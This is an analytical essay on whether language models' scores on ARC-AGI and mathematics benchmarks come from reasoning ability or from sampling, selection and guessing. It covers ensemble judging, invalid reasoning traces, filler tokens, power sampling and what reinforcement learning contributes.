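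His figures allow a rough estimate of how much that effort helped. Reaching 37% would have taken about 43,000 samples with his first prompt, but took about 4,000 with his best one. Better prompts therefore reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of ten, or a little over three bits. The first prompt already contained worked examples, so the designer's full contribution was larger. The selector only ran programs and counted votes, which required no intelligence because every puzzle comes with examples for checking a rule.

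Greenblatt ran the final test on only 100 puzzles, which gives a standard error of five points. He allowed three guesses, although allowing two would have lowered the score only to 48%. His claim to a record was also doubtful, because an earlier solver that scored 34% on the hidden puzzles had scored over 50% on the public ones. Greenblatt said he would not have claimed the record if he had known this. One commenter objected that the public puzzles were almost certainly in GPT-4o's training data, but someone replied that later results on hidden puzzles suggested this did not matter. ARC Prize reported a score of 43% for a version that drew 2,048 programs per puzzle.

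### The o3 preview: six samples or a thousand

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, drawing either 6 or 1,024 samples for each. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with 6 samples and 87.5% with 1,024. The larger run used about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize has put the larger run's cost at $4,560 per puzzle at one set of prices, while Chollet and colleagues put it at about $20,000.

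The preview's improvement over GPT-4o is much too large for selection at test time to explain. Choosing from six samples can raise the success rate at most sixfold (2.6 bits), so the preview's single attempts must have succeeded at least 12.6% of the time on average, and probably far more often. Greenblatt's method would have needed about two million samples to reach 70%, though on a different set of puzzles. The preview achieved most of its score with six samples. Increasing that to 1,024 added 11.8 points, or about 1.6 points for each of the 7.4 doublings, roughly half of Greenblatt's rate.

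ARC Prize's published totals work out to about 55,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt in both runs, so the preview may have tried and dropped many ideas within a single attempt.

Chollet suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, though he said he was speculating. He described each chain as a program in ordinary language, and suggested that the model explores many of them, backtracking as it goes, perhaps with a second model to judge which are promising. He compared this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which explores a tree of possible moves. One weakness he saw is that a plan written in words can't be run and checked against the examples, as a Python program can. Another model has to judge the plan, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems.

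*OpenAI's o3* (2024), an article in the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the idea that o3 uses tree search. It argues that o3 is a single language model trained with reinforcement learning (RL), and that the sample sizes of 6 and 1,024 refer to a majority vote over separate attempts. The count of 55,000 tokens fits this reading because it is a plausible length for one chain of reasoning. The forum post *o3* quotes OpenAI's description of the model as "powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1", the previous reasoning model.

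If a second model guided the search, it could have found a correct chain that the generator produced only rarely, and much of the credit would belong to that model. A majority vote selects the generator's most common answer, so it cannot recover a correct answer that is rare. Using a thousand votes instead of six only identifies the most common answer more reliably. If the preview used a vote, then, the 11.8 points came from puzzles that the generator already tended to get right, and nearly all the ability was in the generator.

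OpenAI's later statements make the preview harder to interpret. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model, with less computing power per question. OpenAI also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which the earlier post described as 75% of the public training puzzles. The released model, which OpenAI did not train directly on the puzzles, scored 41% or 53% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on its reasoning setting, and under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from the training data, the model or the reduced computing power. ARC Prize's analysis also does not establish how the preview chose among its samples.

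Chollet's post gives two other figures to compare with the 87.5%. Brute enumeration, with no language model, could solve up to 50% of ARC-AGI-1. A large ensemble of entries from the Kaggle contest, which strictly limits computing power, could solve 81% of the contest's hidden puzzles. The 81% falls between the preview's two scores, although it comes from a different hidden set. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, an essay on the 2024 solvers, the leading Kaggle entries trained a language model on extra ARC-like puzzles, trained it again on variations of each test puzzle's examples, and generated many candidate answers to vote on.

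In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a very small model from scratch on the puzzles in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, about half the o3 preview's score, and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore weak evidence of general ability, regardless of how o3 solved the puzzles, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 is more informative.

### Twenty-nine candidates and three judges

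*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver that needed far fewer candidates than Greenblatt's. Johan Land, an independent researcher, combined OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The models made up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. In some attempts they worked from text, in others they worked from a picture of the grids, and in others they wrote programs. If the first eight attempts largely agreed, the system stopped there.

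Three further copies of GPT-5.2 selected the final answers. Each read every candidate answer and its reasoning, then picked a first and second choice. A first choice earned two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points became the final guesses. On the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, this method solved 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. The best single model on the leaderboard at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle.

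Land published a breakdown only for the public puzzles, which contain 167 test grids. His figures imply that a majority vote among the candidates would have solved 120 of them. The judges' selections solved seven more, all of them grids where only a minority of the candidates were correct. The judges could also write their own answer, which solved one more grid, for a total of 128. At least one candidate was correct on 144 grids.

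The judges therefore added about five percentage points over a vote. The vote alone would have solved 72% of the public test grids, so most of the system's advantage over a single model seems to come from pooling varied attempts by several strong models. The comparison with single models is rough because their scores are for the hidden puzzles, on which Land's system did about three points worse. Land also relied on a single run and tuned the final set-up on the public puzzles.

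Capable judging produced one of the seven gains, on a puzzle where the solver has to stamp a pattern onto the grid at marked places. Twelve candidates agreed on one wrong answer, eight agreed on another, and only one was right. The judges identified that nearly all the candidates had the stamping rule right and differed only on what to do when a stamp ran over the edge, which the examples didn't settle. They used one guess for each possibility. Identifying that uncertainty is itself reasoning, and the judges could reason about as well as the generator because they were the same model.

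For the same reason, it often made the same mistakes as the generator. In another puzzle, the examples show water flowing downwards, but the test grid adds walls that block it. A few candidates handled the walls correctly, but the judges dismissed them as outliers and followed the majority. The judges passed over a correct candidate on 17 test grids in all.

The candidates also tended to make the same mistakes. On 37 test grids, the first eight attempts agreed closely enough for the system to stop early, and 36 of those answers were right. The exception was a puzzle with a legend that assigns colours to symbols. Every model applied the legend as in the examples, but the intended answer reversed it. The general-ability account predicts that candidates will agree within a few attempts on most of the easier puzzles and share mistakes where the examples are ambiguous. However, similar training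 data could produce the same shared mistakes.

### When refinement helps and when it hurts

Land's experience with refinement seems to contradict Greenblatt's. He got worse results when he had a model write hints for a second attempt, and also when he split the work into three model calls that identified the objects, identified the rule and solved the puzzle. The first stage tended to fix on one interpretation, which made later attempts vary less. He observed this during development but did not measure it in a controlled comparison with equal computing budgets.

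The difference is probably due to the feedback. Greenblatt showed GPT-4o its program's output next to the correct output, and started from 12 different programs. Land's hints came from a model whose idea had not been checked. Land also kept refinement where a model could test its work, and eleven of his 29 candidates came from models that wrote, ran and corrected code. Refinement can work on these puzzles, since a system by the company Poetiq that refines answers from Gemini 3 Pro was third on the leaderboard with 54.0%.

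Detailed instructions caused similar trouble. The more Land told the models how to work, such as by identifying objects first, looking for symmetry, or following numbered steps, the worse they did on hard puzzles. His final prompt contains little more than the grids and a request to explain the answer. Eighteen months earlier, by contrast, Greenblatt's careful prompts had helped as much as taking ten times as many samples. Land's mix of models and formats still mattered. Of the 130 test grids that received all 29 attempts, six were solved only by candidates that worked from pictures and seven only by those that wrote code.

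On one puzzle all 29 candidates failed. A person might see its shapes as spaceships with coloured particles inside, near the exhaust. The rule moves the particles to the nose, so the ship grows in the direction it is flying. To find this rule, a solver has to recognise the shapes, tell inside from outside, work out which end is the front, and use the longest edge to do so. Land counts at least four inferences that depend on one another, and he found that many of the puzzles with no correct candidate required chains of this kind. Harth expected models to fail on such chains.

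A judge that could only select among the candidates could not have solved that puzzle. Choosing from 29 candidates adds fewer than five bits of information, so if the models had a one-in-a-million chance of finding the rule on each attempt, even a perfect selector would fail more than 99.99% of the time. No candidate was correct on 23 of the 167 test grids, and the judges assembled a correct answer from the flawed candidates in only one of those cases.

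### Single models catch up

ARC Prize announced Land's result on 3 February 2026. Within three weeks a single model had scored higher, according to scores collected by There's An AI For That, a website that tracks AI products. The models' developers reported the single-model scores themselves.

| Date in 2026 | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Land's ensemble | 72.9% |
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.2% |
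| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% |

In late 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 are now close to the maximum. AnotherWrapper (2026), a model comparison site, lists verified scores of 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs less than a tenth as much per token as Astra. Land had expected the gap to close because better models would make any fixed ensemble less valuable.

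The simplest interpretation is that the ability to solve these puzzles now lies in the model that generates answers rather than in the procedure that selects among them. In 2024, a model that solved 9% of the public puzzles in one attempt needed thousands of samples and a carefully designed procedure to reach 50%. Two years later, models score much higher on harder puzzles without a separate selector designed for the purpose. This counts against the selection account as a description of how these models work when they answer.

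Leaderboards do not show how many attempts a "single model" makes. *OpenAI's o3* cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that o1 pro, an earlier premium model, chose its answer by a vote among several generated in parallel. If GPT-5.2 Pro did the same, the extra attempts added little to its score. On the leaderboard that Land reproduces, it scored 54.2% at $15.72 per puzzle, while the ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest setting scored 52.9% at $1.90.

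The selection may also have happened earlier, during training. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could train for these tests without seeing the hidden puzzles. A model generates new ARC-like puzzles and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the successful chains of reasoning. After millions of puzzles, the training covers this type of puzzle so densely that a hidden one is no longer very new. ARC Prize believes that something like this has happened with leading models, whether on purpose or not.

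It cites the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think on one puzzle as evidence. ARC files encode colours as digits, and the model correctly wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This shows that the model had been trained on ARC data, but not that Google ran a training loop of the kind described, since the model could have learned the colour code from the public puzzles and years of online discussion about them.

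If ARC Prize is right, a model that now solves a puzzle in one attempt may have learned to do so from an enormous number of filtered attempts in training, and the first of the two accounts would still explain where its skill came from. ARC Prize credits these models with some ability to adapt to new tasks, and notes that base models without a reasoning stage still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But it no longer trusts hidden puzzles that resemble public ones. Its next test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize advises other designers to make their hidden tasks unlike anything they have published.

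## Correct answers reached by guessing or by invalid steps

A lucky guess almost never solves an ARC puzzle, because every cell of the answer grid has to be right. Many other tests require only a number or a choice among five options. A system that makes many attempts at such a question will sometimes give the right answer without having reached it by reasoning.

### How far guessing goes

In *Large Language Monkeys*, the share of problems a model answers correctly at least once keeps rising over thousands of attempts, even for very weak models. Pythia-160M, a very small base model, gets 0.27% of MATH problems right in a single attempt, but 57% right at least once in 10,000 attempts. Either the model has some mathematical ability that rarely shows, or it eventually guesses the right number.

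Suppose the answer to a problem is one of 50 equally likely numbers. A blind guess is right 2% of the time. The chance that 100 independent guesses all miss is 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 13%, so at least one is right about 87% of the time. A guesser who never repeated a number would need at most 50 guesses.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the rise in coverage could come from guessing. Its baseline ignores the question and submits the k most common answers in the dataset's training problems. The paper compares this baseline with k answers from each of twelve Llama, Gemma and Pythia models on the same 128 MATH problems, reusing the earlier study's samples.

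With 1,000 attempts per problem, guessing from the list of common answers covered 73% of the problems. Llama-3-70B covered 97%, so it gave correct answers to most of the problems that guessing missed. All the Pythia models did worse than the list, so their large gains in coverage are not evidence of hidden mathematical ability.

Yona and colleagues also took ten answers from Llama-3-70B and filled the other 990 attempts from the list. This mixture covered 91%, so the first ten samples accounted for three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing. They suspect that models either know an answer or can do little better than an informed guess. That pattern fits the general-ability account, in which success comes early, better than one in which the thousandth sample matters.

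On a second dataset, which asks for facts about people, places and other entities, the list eventually overtook the models' own answers, because some types of question have few possible answers. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since they often repeat answers and the list never does. It also applies only to short answers, since a list of common answers cannot supply a working program. On a set of competition programming problems, the Pythia models solved none in 10,000 attempts, while Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. *Large Language Monkeys* suggests that Pythia was trained on too little code, but the result is also consistent with its correct answers in mathematics being guesses.

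The chains of thought support the same conclusion. Yona and colleagues read ten chains in which Pythia-12B, the best of the models that lost to the list, reached the right answer, and found that nine were invalid. In one problem, two cyclists ride towards each other, and the model must find how far one of them has gone when they meet. It derives 10 = 4x, wrongly concludes that x = 5, and so gives the correct distance of five miles.

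Stronger models more often reach correct answers by valid steps. *Large Language Monkeys* checked 105 chains in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had matched the answer key on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and judged 96 of them valid. Of the 15 chains from problems that the model got right in fewer than a tenth of its attempts, 11 were valid, one was invalid, and three had matched a key that was itself wrong. Valid reasoning can therefore produce a correct answer even on problems the model rarely gets right. These samples are small, however, and the two studies used different problems.

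### Training on whatever reached the right answer

Training a model on a chain that reached the right answer by luck can do lasting damage. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the basic method for training a model on its own successes. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a chain and an answer for every question in a large set. A program discards the chains whose answers are wrong. The developers train the original model on the rest, let the new version attempt the questions again, and repeat until it stops improving.

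A question that the model always gets wrong contributes nothing to this process. For such questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for a chain of reasoning that led to it. They then trained the model on that chain as if it had written it without the hint.

The method raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, from 36.6% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. Training the model on the answers alone gave 60.0%.

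The filter does not check the reasoning, however, and a rough calculation shows how much bad reasoning could get through. If each of GPT-J's first answers came either from sound reasoning, which is always right, or from a blind guess among the five options, then a score of 36.6% means that the model reasoned soundly in 21% of its attempts and guessed in the other 79%. A fifth of the guesses would be right, and these correct guesses would make up 43% of the chains that the filter kept. Zelikman and colleagues mention that simple tricks, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, score about 30% without any reasoning. If GPT-J guessed that well, 74% of the kept chains would be bad.

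The true share was probably lower, because invalid reasoning can be partly right. But the kept chains did include familiar fallacies. A common one is to state that the answer must have a certain property, then assert without explanation that the chosen option has it. Zelikman and colleagues considered filtering out bad reasoning an open problem when guesses are often right, as with yes-or-no questions.

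Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, led more chains to reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Wider sampling therefore lowered the quality of the attempts that passed the filter, although in the selection account it is how a weak generator finds good attempts.

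Developers still use filters of this kind. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, by rewarding correct answers and the right format, but not valid steps.

### Right answers with invalid steps

Nobody can automatically check the steps of a long chain of reasoning written in ordinary English. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues avoided this problem in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026) by using iGSM, which generates artificial school mathematics problems and records exactly which quantities each solution needs. They trained models of 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2 from 2019, only on correct reasoning traces. A program then checked whether every step of a new trace used quantities that were already defined and required by the problem, whether the arithmetic was right, and whether the trace ended with the quantity to be found.

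In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. If a trace adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands, the total is still correct, but the checker rejects the trace.

The models practised on problems of up to 15 operations. On longer ones, they gave fewer correct answers, and fewer of those rested on valid traces:

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
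|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last figure may include some sound reasoning in a broken format, because the checker could not parse 352 of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantities, which is a more serious fault and affects about 16% of the correct answers. The answer can still be correct after such a step because all numbers in iGSM run from 0 to 22, so different quantities sometimes have the same value, and because multiplying by zero cancels an earlier mistake.

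These models answered once, with no sampling. A developer who filtered their answers as STaR does would keep 2,376 traces at the hardest level, including all 750 invalid ones. More than half of the invalid traces looked fine unless compared with the problem.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found the same decline in a model that solves mazes. On mazes of familiar difficulty, 88% of its correct answers had valid traces, compared with 52% on the hardest mazes. In both models, the steps were reliable only when the problems resembled the training data. A broad reasoning ability should not be limited in this way, although nobody would expect one in such small models trained on only one kind of puzzle.

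### Irrelevant traces and rows of dots

Valmeekam and colleagues then tested whether a trace has to be about the problem at all. They used A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising squares of a maze first, to produce 500,000 examples. Each example contained a maze, a log of the squares A* had considered, and the path to the goal. They trained one model on these examples and another on the same mazes and paths, but with each log swapped for one from a different maze. Puduppully and colleagues later tried the same swap on school mathematics.

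| Training text | Mazes | Mathematics, up to 15 operations | Mathematics, exactly 15 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Traces from other problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| Answers only | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |

In the mazes, models trained on irrelevant traces swapped in for the correct ones did slightly better than models trained on correct traces, and far better than models trained on none. On a second kind of maze, with randomly placed walls, models trained on swapped traces scored 89% and those trained on correct ones scored 56%. As the proportion of swapped traces in the training data grew, accuracy fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that a consistent pattern in the training text matters more than its meaning.

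The mathematics results do not support that as a general rule. Irrelevant traces did worse there than no trace, and the 82% average comes mostly from short problems that a model can solve without written working. On problems of 15 operations, accuracy was 99% with valid traces and 25% without them. The maze and mathematics results may differ because the answer to a maze is a long list of moves, which a model can work out one by one, while the mathematics answer is a single number. That would not explain why irrelevant logs beat having none in the maze tests.

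Training on damaged traces can still produce an accurate model. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words in roughly the first fifth of each training trace, and the resulting model matched the original even on the longest problems, though none of its traces passed the check. Much of the working may have survived, because the scrambled part still contained the names and numbers and the rest of the trace was intact. Scrambling the whole trace reduced accuracy on 15-operation problems to 5%.

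Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), in which researchers at New York University found that a string of dots could replace a readable chain of reasoning. A language model runs its network once for each token, so every dot gives it another round of calculation before it has to answer. The effect depended on training, as models trained on a mixture of dots and reasoning chains tailored to each problem gained nothing from dots on some of the longer problems.

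The effect also appears in much larger models, but it is modest. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1% on questions that require adding two facts, and a string of counting numbers raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra rounds to work on the question.

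Hidden calculation of this sort weakens the case against the models as well as the case for them. If a model can do useful work while producing a row of dots, it can also do so while producing an invalid trace, so an invalid trace does not prove that the model was guessing. Puduppully and colleagues make the same reservation about their own results.

### Whether to read traces as thoughts

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue from such experiments that nobody should treat the text before an answer as a record of thinking. They grant that the text improves answers but deny that it leads to them by logical steps a reader can rely on. They also think treating it as thinking is dangerous, and cite a study in which people who saw a model's trace trusted its answer more, whether or not the answer was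 right.

DeepSeek reported an "aha" in R1's traces and presented it as a moment of insight. A person says "aha" after something has changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a model has no such state to change, and that the word only adds one more token to its text. This seems to dismiss the added text too quickly, because the text so far shapes everything a model writes next. Once a trace contains the key idea, the model's later steps can change sharply. But they are right that the word "aha" is not evidence that this has happened.

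Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. After one of the company's models solved a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026, he told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI published a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Bubeck also dismissed an earlier critique by researchers at Apple, blaming it on a quirk in now-obsolete models.

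He has a point about the age and size of the models. Kambhampati co-authored both the maze and the school mathematics studies, which mainly used small models trained on a single formal task. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they retrained an existing eight-billion-parameter model, which is still small. The researchers who spoke to Quanta all accepted that such findings may not apply to the leading systems. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not release their models' raw traces. A 2025 study that Quanta cites found that 30% to 60% of the steps in larger open models had little effect on the answer. That shows a good deal of padding, though many steps did matter.

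Kambhampati hypothesizes that models perform "approximate retrieval", which is somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, the trace helps the model retrieve an answer, and its exact wording hardly matters. He doubts that a model would really describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because he thinks that is much harder than guessing the solution. Guessing is a plausible explanation when a question has 50 possible answers, but much less plausible for a new proof, where every step has to be right and which therefore cannot be reached by a lucky guess. Even so, a valid proof at the end would not show that the text before it was valid.

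### Where the resemblance to people comes from

Filtering chains by their answers favours human-like reasoning only to the extent that human-like chains are right more often than others. If half of a generator's chains read like a person's work but are right no more often than the rest, half of the chains that pass the filter will read that way too. The resemblance must come from the generator's training text. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that models imitate how people explain things in writing, and Shao and Cheng (2025) make a similar argument on purely theoretical grounds in *CoT is Not True Reasoning*.

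Training that rewards only answers supports this, because the style of the reasoning tends to drift. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and DeepSeek had to train the released R1 on additional selected text to make its traces readable, which lowered accuracy, according to Kambhampati and colleagues. In STaR, the chains moved away from the original examples over successive rounds unless the developers kept those examples in the prompt. When Valmeekam and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct paths in the mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81% to 43%. Validity did not fall in the other kind of maze, so the drift is not inevitable.

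Even signs of planning can come from the training text. Earlier researchers noticed that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence that the models plan ahead. Puduppully and colleagues point out that the training traces contained only those quantities. When they trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, it did the same. On 15-operation problems, 40% of its traces had no unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. They also gave the original model familiar kinds of problem but asked for a quantity from the middle of the calculation. It usually stopped where it should, but any unnecessary steps were nearly always towards the quantity normally asked for.

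## Sampling from a base model compared with training it to reason

If signs of planning can come from training text, a base model may already be able to reason well but not do so often. Developers usually address this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero and which makes attempts with correct answers more likely. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to get the same improvement without further training or a checker, by changing only how they sampled from the base model.

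### How power sampling works

A language model gives every possible text a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole text to a power α, then rescales the results so they add up to one. With α = 4, the value that worked best, a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method is promising because models trained with RLVR mostly produce responses that already had a high probability under the base model.

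Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it works on one token at a time, so the two methods can favour opposite choices. Suppose a solution can begin with either of two words. The first leads to a single complete text with 40% probability, and the second leads to three different texts with 20% each. Low-temperature sampling weights the two words by 0.4<sup>4</sup> and 0.6<sup>4</sup>, so it picks the second word 84% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.4<sup>4</sup> and 3 × 0.2<sup>4</sup>, so it picks the first word 84% of the time. Karan and Du argue that power sampling's preference helps with reasoning, because a wrong step can look likely but lead only to unlikely continuations.

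Nobody can compute the rescaled probabilities directly, since that would mean adding up the values for every possible text. Karan and Du use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two texts at a time. The model writes a draft x. The algorithm then picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything from there on, and replaces x with the new version x′ with probability

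A = min{1, [p(x′)<sup>α</sup> / p(x)<sup>α</sup>] × [q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)]}

Here p is the base model's probability for a text, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ as a rewrite of x. If the rewrites come from ordinary sampling, the probability of accepting one reduces to (p(x′)/p(x))<sup>α−1</sup>, capped at 1. With α = 4, the algorithm always accepts a more probable rewrite and has a one-in-eight chance of accepting one that is half as probable. After enough rewrites, each text appears about as often as it would under the power distribution.

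In practice, Karan and Du drew the rewrites at a low temperature. The probabilities of the individual tokens then cancel out of the rule, so it favours rewrites in which the model was more certain of each next token. They built each response in blocks of 192 tokens and proposed ten rewrites after each block. For a response of average length, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as writing it once.

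Power sampling is therefore a form of sampling and selection in which the base model both generates the attempts and selects among them. The procedure does not test whether an answer is right.

### Results on easier problems

Karan and Du compared four ways of getting a single answer from three small models. They tested the models on MATH500 (500 problems from the MATH dataset), HumanEval (164 short programming tasks) and GPQA (198 difficult multiple-choice science questions). The reinforcement learning used only MATH problems, so the other two tests show how far its effects carry over to other kinds of problems.

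| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
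| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH500, power sampling brings both Qwen models within four points of their trained versions, and on programming they outperform the trained versions. But lowering the temperature, which takes no extra compute, alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains on MATH500 and 13 of the 21 that Qwen2.5-7B gains.

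The Phi results are weaker evidence than they look. Developers had already trained Phi-3.5-mini-instruct to follow instructions, so it is not a base model. Reinforcement learning barely changed its mathematics score and lowered its programming score, so power sampling's 60-point lead on HumanEval is over a model that training had made worse at programming.

As the number of attempts at each MATH500 problem grows, power sampling's coverage stays above the trained model's and eventually matches the base model's. This suggests that power sampling makes the base model succeed more often on problems it could already solve, without enabling it to solve new ones.

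### A test on harder problems

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling on 120 problems from four years of the AIME contest. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained from it with reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling did not consistently recover any of this gain. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for standard sampling, but always taking the most probable next token scored 13.3%. On the other 90 problems it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling did slightly worse than standard sampling in both years tested.

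Power sampling did help on MATH500, but by only 2.4 to 3.5 points across three models, which is 18% to 27% of what training added. This differs from the earlier results partly because Zhang and colleagues' baseline used standard sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which is already fairly low. The baseline cannot explain the whole difference, because power sampling still closed 61% and 70% of the gap to training for Karan and Du's two Qwen models when measured from those models' own low-temperature scores. How far power sampling can replace training on easier problems therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and on how good the training was.

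On AIME, the method also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition from 7% to 13%. A likely reason is that repetitive text is very predictable, so a selector that favors probable text will tend to keep it.

The test may also have given the sampler too few rewrites. Zhang and colleagues kept the original setting of 16 blocks with ten rewrites each, but raised the limit per response from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. Each block could therefore run to about 512 tokens instead of 192, and Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more rewrites. Nobody has yet shown whether more rewrites would help on these problems.

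Majority voting is much simpler than power sampling and did better. Zhang and colleagues report results for votes over 16 attempts in each contest year. The base model's average over the four years is 16.7%, which recovers nearly three-quarters of the gain from training. Because its responses are shorter, 16 of them take only about eight times as many tokens as one response from the trained model. Sampling and selection can therefore recover much of the gain even on hard problems, though power sampling did not. Voting also helps the trained model, which reaches 25.8%.

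### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

Zhang and colleagues combined the two models to find out where the gain from training lies. At every position, each model computes its most probable next token from the text so far. If the two tokens differ, the combined system uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, it samples from the base model as usual.

The models differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token at those positions raised the base model's pass@1 to 18.4%, achieving 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval of 77% to 109%). All these responses began with "Alright", as the trained model's responses usually do, so Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the base model only that word.

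| Method | pass@1 on AIME | Share of the gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's token at disagreements | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The 35% figure for a single word is imprecise. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright, I" gave 11.6%, or 17% of the gain, and the base model's own score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The later tokens clearly matter more, since they added 5.2 points to the score with the same opening. Most of that increase disappeared when the system used the base model's most likely token at the same positions.

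The 4% figure also understates the trained model's contribution. The trained model processes every position to determine where the two models differ, and a response contains about 250 tokens from the trained model. Each changes what the base model writes next, so the responses become nearly twice as long as the base model's own.

A borrowed token is never the base model's first choice, so the base model gives it a probability of at most one half. The chance that the base model would write the same 250 tokens at those points is at most 1 in 2<sup>250</sup>. Picking the best of a thousand finished attempts raises the chance of getting a particular response by a factor of at most a thousand, or about 2<sup>10</sup>, so no practical amount of selection could reproduce a response of this kind. But it doesn't have to, because many different texts lead to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues examined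 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. The number of borrowed tokens that mattered is unknown and could be small.

### Why "Wait" does not work on its own

Some of the borrowed tokens look like a person stopping to think. In one response, after the text reaches the total 404 + 405 = 809, the trained model supplies "Wait", and the base model then checks whether it has counted anything twice. The trained model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response on average, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

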